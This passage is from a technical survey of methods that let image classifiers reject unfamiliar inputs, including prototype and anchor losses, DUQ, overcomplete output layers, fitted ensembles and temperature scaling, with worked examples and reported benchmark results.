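where $\mu_i$ is the prototype, $\tau_i$ a learned threshold and $\xi$ a constant. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 only inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{\tau_i}$ around the prototype. With $\mu_i = 4$, $\tau_i = 4$ and $\xi = 1$, a feature of 4 gets 0.98 and a feature of 20 gets practically zero.

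With CIFAR-100 as the known data and six other datasets as unknowns, an ordinary softmax network had an average AUROC of 76.6 per cent. Prototypes with a softmax reached 78.6, prototypes with one-versus-rest training 80.9, and the hybrid loss 81.5. On 500 ImageNet classes, with photographs of textures as unknowns and frozen features from a vision transformer, the four methods scored, in the same order, 86.4, 87.6, 91.2 and 90.7.

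In the ImageNet test, the score from one-versus-rest training was much worse than the ordinary layer's at identifying the classifier's own mistakes, with an area under the risk–coverage curve of 0.069 against 0.037. The hybrid loss reduced this area to 0.034. Changing the score can also close much of the gap without a new layer. With ResNet50 trained on the same 500 classes, one-versus-rest prototypes reached an AUROC of 86.8 per cent, while an ordinary softmax network scored by its largest logit reached 87.8.

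### Fixed anchors

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix the centres before training. The logits of $N$ classes form a vector $z$ with $N$ entries. The *anchor* $c_i$ of class $i$ has 10 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With $d_i = \|z - c_i\|$, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y .$$

The logarithm rewards being closer to the correct anchor than to the others, and the term $\lambda d_y$ rewards being close to it in absolute terms. After training, Miller and colleagues move each anchor to the mean position of the correctly classified training examples. They reject an input if even the smallest of the rejection scores

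$$r_i = d_i \left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}\right)$$

is above a threshold.

The factor in brackets can make the score small even when the distance is large. With three classes and unmoved anchors, logits of (7, 3, 0) lie 4.2 from the nearest anchor and have a rejection score of 0.016. Logits of (100, 0, 0) lie 90 away but score only 0.005, so they are rated as more familiar. The score eventually rises without limit, because two unsquared distances cannot differ by more than the distance between the anchors, but at (1000, 0, 0) it is still only 0.09. Using the distance $d_i$ alone would avoid this problem.

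The method nevertheless did well on real images. With CIFAR-10 as known and house numbers as unknown, its correct classification rate at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent was 68.3 per cent, against 46.0 for a softmax network. With CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns, it was 32.5 per cent, against 23.4 for softmax. Fixed anchors also needed about half as many training passes through the data as learned centres, and their advantage in AUROC grew as the number of known classes rose from 10 to 50.

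### Radial units and shared features

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, replaces the sigmoid with a bump around each class centre. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort and colleagues define the output for class $c$ as

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2 s^2}\right) ,$$

where $W_c$ is a matrix of weights for the class, $e_c$ its centre with $n$ entries, and $s$ the width of the bump. With $s = 0.1$, a typical difference of 0.1 per entry gives an output of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. Training uses the one-versus-rest loss with $K_c$ in place of the sigmoids, while each centre follows a moving average of its class's transformed feature vectors. The largest $K_c$ serves as the familiarity score.

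The output falls towards zero in every direction in feature space except those that $W_c$ maps to zero. It may not fall in every direction in input space, because different inputs can have the same features. Suppose the fruit network computes $f(x) = 6 - \max(0,\, 6 - x)$, which equals the weight up to 6 kg and stays at 6 for anything heavier. The 7.3 kg training watermelon and the 50 kg object then both get a feature of 6, so any output layer will give them the same score.

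To prevent this *feature collapse*, a network would have to satisfy

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\leq\; L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, with $L_1 > 0$. DUQ encourages such behaviour with a penalty that keeps the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the input near a fixed size. *probly* (2026) describes a different approach in a related method: spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input, together with connections that add a layer's input to its output. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two bounds into the network itself. Such sensitivity has a price, since the dog in a raincoat is far from the training dogs in pixels and the classifier should still recognise it.

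DUQ is also hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to produce a model of reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet50. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and starting from a pretrained network made training possible, but the results remained unstable. When images of house numbers served as the unknown inputs, the fully trained version had a detection score of 88.7 with a spread of 6.3, compared with 89.6 and a spread of 1.6 for a method that fits a density to the features after training.

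### What each layer costs

The table compares each layer's accuracy on known classes with that of an ordinary softmax. The last column gives the largest number of known classes in the experiments, which is not necessarily the method's limit.

| Output layer | Accuracy, with softmax in brackets | Training | Known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids (Li and Shelhamer) | CIFAR-10: 93.9% (93.9%); corrupted ImageNet: 15.1% (18.2%) | Simple if only the last layer changes | 1,000 |
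| Prototypes with softmax (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10: 92.6% (92.5%); Chinese characters: 97.6% (97.6%) | Needs a suitable $\gamma$ and weight for the prototype loss | 3,755 |
| Prototypes with one-versus-rest loss (Cheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-100: 78.0% (75.8%); ImageNet subset: 79.3% (79.4%) | Benefits from the hybrid loss when classes are many | 500 |
| Anchors (Miller and colleagues) | About equal on all datasets tested | Stable over a wide range of settings | 50 |
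| Radial units (*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*) | Good on CIFAR-10; at first no usable model on CIFAR-100 | Hard; width, centre updates and learning rate must match | 1,000, after changes |

Part of the 2.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the training settings. The prototype networks used a batch size of 64 and the softmax network used 128. Cheng and colleagues found that a batch size of 128 lowered the prototype network's accuracy by about a point.

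A broader comparison gives little reason to expect distance-based outputs to reject unknowns better. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks with four losses and used a rejection score suited to each. Cross-entropy and a prototype loss had comparable accuracy on known classes, but cross-entropy had the most consistent AUROC, whether or not the unknowns resembled the known classes.

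## Giving each class several outputs

The output layers described so far compute one value per class. With several outputs per class, a classifier can also check whether those outputs agree. If training has made them agree on inputs from the known classes, disagreement is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But outputs trained on the same examples for the same class may agree on unfamiliar inputs too, in which case the extra outputs don't help detect them.

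### Error-correcting output codes

Spreading a class over several outputs is older than deep learning. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a *codeword*, a string of zeros and ones, and train one output to predict each bit. For four classes, their construction produces seven bits:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
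| A | 1111111 |
| B | 0000111 |
| C | 0011001 |
| D | 0101010 |

Any two of these codewords differ in four positions. If one output is wrong, the string is still closer to the correct codeword than to any other, so the classifier recovers the class. In general, if any two codewords differ in at least $d$ positions, the classifier can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits. With one output per class, the codewords are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, any two of which differ in only two positions, so the classifier can't correct any errors.

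The outputs $b_j$ lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier chooses the class whose codeword $W_i$ has the smallest distance $\sum_j |b_j - W_{ij}|$. Dietterich and Bakiri measure confidence as the distance to the second-nearest codeword minus the distance to the nearest. Outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 are 1.8 from A's codeword and 3.4 from C's, the next nearest, so the confidence is 1.6. A perfect match gives a confidence of 4, and seven outputs of 0.5 give 0.

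A code of this kind lets a classifier answer "unknown" when the outputs are not close to any codeword. Only 32 of the 128 seven-bit strings are within one bit of a codeword, so if unfamiliar inputs produced random bits, three quarters of them would match no class. With the 15-bit code that Dietterich and Bakiri give for ten digits, which corrects three errors, 82 per cent would match no class. Real outputs are not random, and an unfamiliar input that looks like a known class will produce many of the same bits.

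Dietterich and Bakiri tested rejection only on inputs from known classes. They used *rejection curves*, which plot the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of inputs rejected. (A risk–coverage curve contains the same information.) One task was to pronounce each letter of an English word. Neural networks with one output per class got 72.9 per cent of the letters right, and networks with an error-correcting code got 74.9 per cent.

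More outputs did not always improve rejection. With a 61-bit code, the pronunciation networks' accuracy on accepted answers rose steadily to 100 per cent as they rejected more. With a 159-bit code, it fell at high rejection rates, when only the most confident answers were left. Dietterich and Bakiri found in several tasks that very long codes were usually best when the classifier rejected little and codes of 60 to 80 bits were better when it rejected a lot, but they had no explanation for this.

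The method depends on the outputs making different mistakes. If two positions have the same bits for every class, their outputs learn the same task and tend to fail together. This also happens if the bits are opposite for every class, because swapping the zeros and ones does not change what an output has to learn. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore looked for codes in which no two positions have nearly identical or nearly opposite bits across the classes.

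### The competitive overcomplete output layer

Kardan and Stanley break that rule by giving several outputs identical targets. Their *competitive overcomplete output layer*, or COOL, replaces each class's output with $\omega$ units, where $\omega$ is the *degree of overcompleteness*. One softmax covers the units of all $K$ classes, so the $\omega K$ outputs sum to one. For a training example of class $y$, the target is $1/\omega$ for each unit of that class and 0 for every other unit.

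Let $p_{ij}$ be the output of unit $j$ of class $i$. The score of the class is the product of its units, rescaled so that its maximum is 1:

$$s_i = \omega^{\omega} \prod_{j=1}^{\omega} p_{ij} .$$

With $\omega = 5$, if all five units output their target of 0.2, the score is $5^5 \times 0.2^5 = 1$. Outputs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 also sum to 1, but their score is only 0.28. With $\omega = 1$, the layer is an ordinary softmax.

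The cross-entropy loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\omega}\sum_{j=1}^{\omega} \log p_{yj} = \log \omega - \frac{1}{\omega} \log s_y ,$$

so training directly raises the score of the correct class. The loss is lowest when all of that class's units are at $1/\omega$.

Kardan and Stanley also allow each class an exponent $\sigma_i$, called the *softness*, which turns its score $s_i$ into $s_i^{\sigma_i}$. Softness is applied to the score itself, unlike temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. They suggest choosing the softness so that the average score matches the accuracy on a validation set. For example, if the average score is 0.9 but only 70 per cent of the answers are right, the softness should be 3.385, because $0.9^{3.385} = 0.7$. They left it at 1 in their experiments, except in one illustration. A softness shared by all classes cannot change which of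 two inputs scores higher, so it does not affect AUROC.

### What a larger ω does by itself

A low score can mean that the class received too little probability or that its units disagree. To separate the two, let $P_i$ be the sum of the class's units. Then

$$s_i = P_i^{\,\omega} \times \prod_{j=1}^{\omega} \frac{\omega\, p_{ij}}{P_i} .$$

The sum $P_i$ acts as an ordinary softmax probability. The product on the right measures agreement among the units of the class. It is 1 when they are all equal and smaller otherwise.

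If the units always agreed, the score would be $P_i^{\,\omega}$. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a high power makes it much smaller, so a larger $\omega$ rejects more inputs at any fixed threshold, even if it is no better at separating known from unknown inputs. The table shows how large this effect is when all the units of a class are equal.

| $\omega$ | Score if every unit is at 90% of its target | $P_i$ needed for a score of 0.5 | $P_i$ needed for a score of 0.99 |
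|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.9900 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.871 | 0.9980 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.933 | 0.9990 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.966 | 0.9995 |
| 80 | 0.0002 | 0.991 | 0.9999 |

An engineer could get the same effect from an ordinary softmax by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.991. The units add information only when they disagree. Comparing methods at a fixed threshold therefore mixes the effect of a stricter threshold with any real improvement. AUROC does not have this problem, because raising every score to the same power does not change their order.

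Setting the softness to $1/\omega$ also removes the effect. Units at 90 per cent of their targets then score 0.9 for any $\omega$, and the five disagreeing units from the example score 0.78.

### Why the units should disagree

Kardan and Stanley argue that competition keeps the units of a class different. Near a training example, the units of the correct class sum to almost one, so raising one of them lowers the others. The gradients for two units therefore point in opposite directions, and nothing drives units that start with different weights toward the same weights. Far from the training data, nothing holds the units at $1/\omega$, so their outputs differ. Kardan and Stanley recommend large random starting weights in the output layer, so that the units differ from the start.

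This explains why the units *can* disagree on an unfamiliar input, but the loss does not reward disagreement. It pushes the units towards equal outputs on the training data, so any disagreement on other inputs depends on differences between the units that remain after training.

An example shows where those differences can remain. Suppose a class has two units that compute the logits $2a + b$ and $2a - b$ from two features, $a$ and $b$. In all training examples of the class, $a$ is between 1 and 3 and $b$ is zero, so the two logits are equal. Suppose also that the units of the other classes stay near zero.

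An unknown with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ gets logits of 7 and 1. The units output 0.998 and 0.002, which still sum to 1, but the score is about 0.01. An unknown with $a = 10$ and $b = 0$ gets two equal logits of 20 and a score of 1. The layer therefore detects the unusual $b$ but not the unusual $a$. If $b$ had also varied among the training examples, training would have removed the difference between the units, and the layer would have detected neither.

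In a ReLU network, inputs very far from the data should nevertheless get low scores. The theorem of Hein and colleagues, applied to individual units instead of classes, implies that along almost every ray from the origin, one unit eventually gets nearly all the probability. Every class then has at least one unit near zero, so every product tends to zero. The same linear growth that makes an ordinary softmax confident about these inputs therefore makes this layer reject them. The argument requires that no two units have the same weights, and it holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover unknowns that resemble a known class.

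Kardan and Stanley illustrated the effect with the two concentric circles, where conventional networks had also given high scores in the empty disc in the middle. With five units per class, the network gave high scores only in narrow bands around the circles. When they removed the softmax, so that the units no longer competed, the high scores again spread well beyond the data. Increasing $\omega$ tightened the high-scoring regions, while adding hidden layers loosened them and sometimes partly filled the disc.

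### One digit and one noise image

For one-class recognition, Kardan and Stanley trained ten separate networks, one for each MNIST digit. Each network also had a second class containing a single image of random pixels, repeated as many times as there were images of the digit. This image was the only known unknown. They set $\omega$ to 80 and compared the result with conventional networks trained on the same data.

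They tested the networks together by giving each test image to all ten and choosing the digit whose network had the highest score. The overcomplete networks were right 75.7 per cent of the time, and the conventional ones 60 per cent. The threshold problem does not affect this comparison, because raising all ten scores to the same power does not change which is highest. The result is therefore some evidence that the units' disagreement was informative, although a single classifier trained on all ten digits is far more accurate than 75.7 per cent.

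Kardan and Stanley also applied a threshold of 0.5 to each network separately. The conventional networks rejected almost none of the other digits, while the overcomplete ones rejected about 60 per cent by the time their accuracy had levelled off, and still accepted about 40 per cent. This gap is harder to interpret, because with 80 units per class a score of 0.5 requires a total probability of at least 0.991, and they do not report how many digits the conventional networks would have rejected at that threshold.

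Kardan and Stanley also tried $\omega = 20$ and $\omega = 50$ and found that higher values gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection. They give no figures, so we can't tell whether the larger layer separated the digits better or only moved to a different point on the same trade-off curve.

### Merging separately trained networks

The clearest evidence comes from a test that Kardan and Stanley call *separable concept learning*. They split the ten classes of a dataset into five pairs, trained one network on each pair, and merged the five networks by choosing the class with the highest score among all ten. Only one of the networks has been trained on pictures of a 7, for example, so any of the other four can cause an error by scoring one of its own classes higher. The test needs no threshold and no outside dataset.

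As a control, Kardan and Stanley also tried adding the units of each class instead of multiplying them, which gives the total $P_i$ regardless of agreement. Since $P_i^{\,\omega}$ and $P_i$ rank the classes in the same order, any difference between multiplying and adding must come from agreement. The figures are percentages of images that the merged networks classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary output | Units added | Units multiplied |
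|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test images, fully connected | 64.4 | 64.9 | 82.2 |
| MNIST test images, convolutional | 79.4 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 training images, convolutional | 64.2 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10 test images, convolutional | 48.6 | 48.7 | 47.1 |

On the digits, agreement improved results by 17 points for the fully connected network and by between 5 and 6 points for the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, it improved results on the training images by 8 points but slightly worsened results on the test images.

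Kardan and Stanley attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the large difference between its training and test images. A new photograph of a cat may differ so much from the training cats that the cat units give different outputs for it too, and the penalty for such differences then applies to known-class inputs as well as unknowns. Tight borders around classes usually have this drawback. Good results on digits, which vary little, may therefore not carry over to photographs.

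The gains on MNIST were larger in a variant without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the activations inside a network. They were about 13 points for the convolutional network and 25 for the fully connected one. But the validation set in that variant contained all ten digits, so Kardan and Stanley selected each network partly by using digits it had not been trained on. In the main experiment, each network's validation set contained only the two classes it was trained on.

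None of this reduced closed-set accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the overcomplete network trained more than twice as fast as the conventional one and reached a higher final accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with $\omega = 20$, its accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the conventional network. Any loss of accuracy appears only when the classifier starts to reject inputs or compares scores between networks.

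### Fooling the layer

Kardan and Stanley also measured how easy it is to construct a meaningless image that the network accepts. They fed random numbers into a small *generator* network that outputs an image, passed that image to the classifier, and trained the generator by gradient descent to raise the classifier's score for a chosen digit. A trial succeeded if the score passed 99 per cent within 10,000 updates. They ran 20 trials for each digit, and the overcomplete network had $\omega = 10$.

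The generator fooled the conventional network in all 200 trials, after fewer than 13 updates on average. It fooled the overcomplete network in 47 per cent of trials and needed more than 5,000 updates on average. Closed-set accuracy was practically the same, at 99.14 per cent for the conventional network and 99.18 for the overcomplete one. Unaltered random noise never fooled the overcomplete network, while the conventional one confidently classified it as an 8 more than 60 per cent of the time.

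The closed-set accuracies don't measure the accuracy lost to this resistance, because they include digits that score below the 99 per cent threshold. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (Spigler, 2017) therefore reports the correct classification rate, which is the accuracy with the threshold applied.

Spigler compared a conventional network, the same network with an overcomplete layer ($\omega = 10$), and a method of his own that multiplies the softmax probabilities by a confidence factor from a denoising autoencoder. Such an autoencoder learns to restore training images from noisy copies. For an input $x$ with $D$ pixels and reconstruction $r(x)$, the main part of the factor is

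$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{D}\,\|r(x) - x\|\right) ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With small noise, $r(x) - x$ is proportional to the slope of the logarithm of the data's probability density, so it is close to zero at the peaks of the density. It is also close to zero at the bottom of the valleys between peaks, and a second term lowers the confidence there.

All figures are percentages. The "fooled" columns give the share of the 200 trials in which a generator succeeded at that threshold.

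| Dataset | Output | Accuracy, no threshold | Accuracy at 90% | Accuracy at 99% | Fooled at 90% | Fooled at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | Overcomplete | 99.3 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 34.5 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | With autoencoder | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 91.7 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 100 | 30.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Overcomplete | 91.2 | 87.0 | 65.3 | 0 | 0 |
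| Fashion-MNIST | With autoencoder | 91.6 | 77.8 | 64.9 | 0 | 0 |

At the 99 per cent threshold, accuracy with the overcomplete layer was 5.5 points lower than with the ordinary output on MNIST and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. Much of this difference comes from the power $\omega$. When ten units agree, a score of 0.99 requires a total of 0.999, which is far stricter than the ordinary network's threshold of 0.99.

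A fairer comparison is between the overcomplete layer with a 90 per cent threshold and the ordinary output with a 99 per cent threshold, because a score of 0.9 from ten equal units corresponds to a total of 0.9895. On MNIST, the overcomplete layer then loses 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the fooling rate falls from 99 to 34.5 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, it loses 2.3 points, and the rate falls from 30.5 per cent to zero. The stricter threshold therefore does not account for all of the reduction in fooling, and the loss of accuracy is moderate.

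That conclusion holds only for networks with ReLU hidden units. Kardan and Stanley had used logistic (sigmoid) units, and when Spigler switched all three networks to these, the generator fooled the overcomplete network in 95.5 per cent of trials at the 99 per cent threshold, compared with 91 per cent for the ordinary network. The overcomplete network was also less accurate at that threshold (96.6 per cent, compared with 98.4). A possible reason is that logistic features, unlike ReLU features, cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart the logits of two units can move on a strange input.

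Kardan and Stanley found a fooling rate of 47 per cent with logistic units and Spigler found 95.5 per cent, a difference that the choice of hidden unit does not explain. Spigler trained for a fixed 100 passes through the data instead of stopping early, and used more filters in each convolutional layer. The fooling rate also depends on how hard one searches for fooling images. When Spigler raised the generator's learning rate a hundredfold, the rate for the overcomplete ReLU network at the 90 per cent threshold rose from 34.5 to 56.5 per cent. A low fooling rate is therefore weak evidence that no fooling images exist.

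In the main tests, the generator received its error signal from the classifier's outputs before the autoencoder's factor was applied. This favoured the autoencoder, so Spigler repeated the attack on the final scores. At the 99 per cent threshold, the attack never fooled the overcomplete network and fooled the autoencoder version in 1 per cent of trials.

### Conflicting one-class results

The overcomplete layer did much worse in Spigler's one-class test. He trained on one class of images at a time and used the other nine as unknowns. Its average AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.952 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.964 for the autoencoder method. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on the power $\omega$, so the low figure means that the units' scores separated known from unknown images poorly.

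The earlier experiment with $\omega = 80$ used a different set-up in almost every respect, so this failure does not imply that the earlier experiment failed too.

| | Kardan and Stanley | Spigler |
|---|---|---|
| Units per class | 80 | 10 |
| Known unknowns | One noise image, repeated | None |
| Hidden units | Logistic | ReLU |
| Measure | Choice among ten networks; rejection at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC |
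| Compared with | Conventional networks | Support vector machine and autoencoder |

The lack of a noise image may matter most. Without negatives, the network can collapse as Deep SVDD can, in this case by outputting $1/\omega$ from every unit of the known class whatever the input. Any rejection then depends on differences between the units that training happened not to remove. Including one noise image rules out this solution, but the network still only has to tell digits from static.

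Spigler also tuned the methods unequally. For the autoencoder, he used stronger regularisation and more noise in the one-class test on digits than in the other tests, but he kept $\omega$ at 10 and acknowledges that higher values might do better. Kardan and Stanley never compared their one-class networks with a support vector machine on the same data. They cite other researchers' experiment on six of the digits, in which a support vector machine had an accuracy of about 52 per cent, but give no rejection rate. To find out which difference matters, one would have to train networks with 10 and 80 units per class, each with and without the noise image, and measure the AUROC of all four.

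The size of the output layer is rarely an obstacle in small problems. In Spigler's networks, using ten units per class raised the number of weights only from 1.31 million to 1.35 million. But with 1,000 classes, 80 units per class and a feature vector of 2,048 entries, the output layer alone would need 164 million weights, compared with 2 million with one unit per class.

### Fitted ensembles

Error-correcting codes rely on the principle that outputs with different tasks are more likely to disagree than outputs with the same task. *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles* (Kardan, Sharma and Stanley, 2021) applies this principle in a *fitted ensemble*, which combines an ordinary classifier with several others that learn coarser versions of the problem, in which classes are merged into *superclasses*. *Towards More Reliable Neural Network Learning Models* (Kardan,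 2019) presents the overcomplete layer and fitted ensembles as two ways to reduce overconfident predictions.

An input cannot be more likely to belong to a class than to a superclass that contains that class. The ensemble enforces this by giving each class the smallest probability that any of its classifiers assigns to that class or to a superclass containing it. Suppose there are four classes, A to D, with one classifier for the superclasses {A, D} and {B, C} and another for {A, B} and {C, D}.

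| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| {A, D} or {B, C} | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| {A, B} or {C, D} | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The ordinary classifier would be 90 per cent confident in A. The minimum for A is only 0.30, and the four final values sum to 0.40, which leaves 0.60 that can count as evidence that the input is unknown. Taking the minimum avoids the shrinkage caused by multiplying many outputs, although adding a member can still lower the scores but never raise them.

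Kardan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST and tested them on images of letters. A conventional ensemble of 50 networks assigned more than 95 per cent confidence to roughly 34 per cent of the letters. With five fitted ensembles, containing 25 networks in all, that share was about 15.5 per cent, so the improvement does not come from using more networks.

In their merged-networks test, they split the classes of each dataset into two halves, trained an ensemble on each half and merged the two. Fitted ensembles raised the accuracy from 98.3 to 98.7 per cent on MNIST, from 82.4 to 83.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 60.8 to 62.8 on CIFAR-100. But each half had three fitted ensembles of four networks, against three single networks in the conventional version, and gains of two points or less are unimpressive for four times as many networks.

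The ImageNet experiment compared a fitted ensemble of three networks with two conventional pairs. One pair used the same network design as the fitted ensemble, and the other combined two deeper networks of different sizes. The figures are percentages, and the last three rows are AUROCs for telling ImageNet photographs from other images.

| | Fitted ensemble | Pair with the same design | Pair with different designs |
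|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 76.5 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Mean confidence when right | 74.7 | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 30.0 | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 94.9 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Textures | 80.8 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| House numbers | 83.0 | 37.7 | 97.3 |

The fitted ensemble's confidence fell somewhat on right answers and much more on wrong ones, while its accuracy did not fall. It also beat the pair with the same design on all three kinds of unknowns. The superclasses account for much of the improvement. On house numbers, the two superclass networks scored 87.4 per cent without the third network, an ordinary classifier, which scored 40.2 per cent on its own.

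The pair with different designs used no superclasses. It did far better still on house numbers but slightly worse than the fitted ensemble on textures. Varying the architecture is another way to make networks disagree, and which way works better depends on the unknown inputs. Kardan and colleagues suggest combining the two.

*Fool the COOL* (Wagner, Panati and Brüggenwirth, 2021) later proposed the overcomplete layer for networks that identify targets in radar images, where its confidence varied more than that of a softmax. The paper tested robustness with adversarial examples, which are images from known classes altered so slightly that they look the same but the network misclassifies them. Because these images still belong to known classes, the test does not measure how well the layer rejects new kinds of target.

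## Setting the scale of the outputs

Multiplying every logit of a classifier by ten leaves its answers the same but pushes its highest probability close to one for most inputs. In an ordinary classifier, this scale results from training rather than from a deliberate choice. It affects both how confident the classifier is and which inputs a threshold rejects.

### Three factors in a logit

The dot product in a logit is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

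$$g_i(x) = \|w_i\|\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_i + b_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the weight vector of class $i$ and the feature vector. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 and no offsets, and an input has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With a feature magnitude of 2, the logits are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and the confidence is 0.62. With a magnitude of 10, the logits are 8, 3 and 1 and the confidence is 0.99. The feature vector points in the same direction both times, so the answer is the same.

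The length of a class's weight vector scales only that class's logit, so it can change which class is predicted. If the second weight vector had length 3, at a feature magnitude of 2 the second logit would be 1.8 and the second class would be predicted with a confidence of 0.50. Only the cosine measures how well the input's direction matches the class.

Ordinary training keeps increasing the scale. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, point out that once an input is correctly classified, lengthening its logit vector without changing its direction always lowers the cross-entropy loss. In the example, the larger feature magnitude lowers the loss from 0.48 to 0.008 if the first class is correct. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average length of the logit vector grew for both CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers,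 which the network had never seen. The growth therefore raises confidence on unknown inputs too.

### Temperature after training

The simplest way to change the scale of a finished network is to divide its logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)/T}} .$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T > 0$ keeps the largest logit the largest, so the predicted class and the closed-set accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the entropy of the probabilities rises with the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the top class gets all the probability, and as $T$ grows without limit, every class gets an equal share. They also prove that no other linear transformation of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged.

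Temperature can, however, change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence.

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | At $T = 5$ | At $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.3349 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.3338 |

The order switches at a temperature of about 1.44. A threshold between the two inputs' confidences would reject the first input at $T = 1$ and the second at $T = 5$. With two classes the order cannot switch, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

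Temperature scaling can change the ranking of uncertainty scores when there are more than two classes, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes it as leaving the ranking unchanged. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a change of ranking in practice. Dividing the logits of ten trained networks by about 15 removed 66 per cent of the softmax score's lead over another score.

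Temperature is usually used for calibration, with $T$ chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that the network has not trained on. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in $1/T$, which makes the search easy, and that at the best temperature the average loss equals the loss expected under the network's own probabilities. Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its logits, which gives a confidence of 0.982, but only 90 per cent of its answers are right. The best temperature is $4/\ln 9 = 1.82$, which lowers the confidence to 0.90.

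The fit fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. With a small set this can happen by luck, and the network would then be more overconfident than before. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

Calibration temperatures are usually close to 1. *STAMP* (2026) fitted a temperature for each network in a range of ImageNet networks, using 2,000 held-out images, and the temperature was at most 1.37 for every network with a working output layer. Researchers who use temperature to detect unknown inputs have chosen far higher values.

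### Why ODIN uses a temperature of 1,000

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which takes the largest softmax probability at a high temperature as its familiarity score. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, raising the temperature to about 100 improved detection, and raising it further made little difference.

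The reason lies in the gaps between the largest logit and the others. If $\delta_i$ is the gap to class $i$, the confidence is exactly $1/(1 + \sum_i e^{-\delta_i/T})$, where the sum runs over the other $K - 1$ classes. At $T = 1$, a class with a large gap adds almost nothing to the sum, so the confidence depends mostly on the closest competitors. At a high temperature, expanding the exponentials gives

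$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)} ,$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap and $U_2$ the average squared gap. As $T$ grows, the term with $U_2$ fades and the score ranks inputs by $U_1$, the largest logit minus the average of the others. (The maximum-logit score, which needs no temperature, is a close relative.) In the table, $U_1$ is 7 for the first input and 2 for the second.

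Liang and colleagues give an example of why this might help. For a photograph of a dog, their network's logit for "dog" was the largest, the one for "cat" was close behind, and those for vehicles were far lower. An image from another dataset also had one large logit, but its other logits lay close together. At $T = 1$, the high "cat" logit lowers the dog photograph's maximum softmax probability. At a high temperature, the much lower vehicle logits also affect that probability, and they raise it relative to the other image's.

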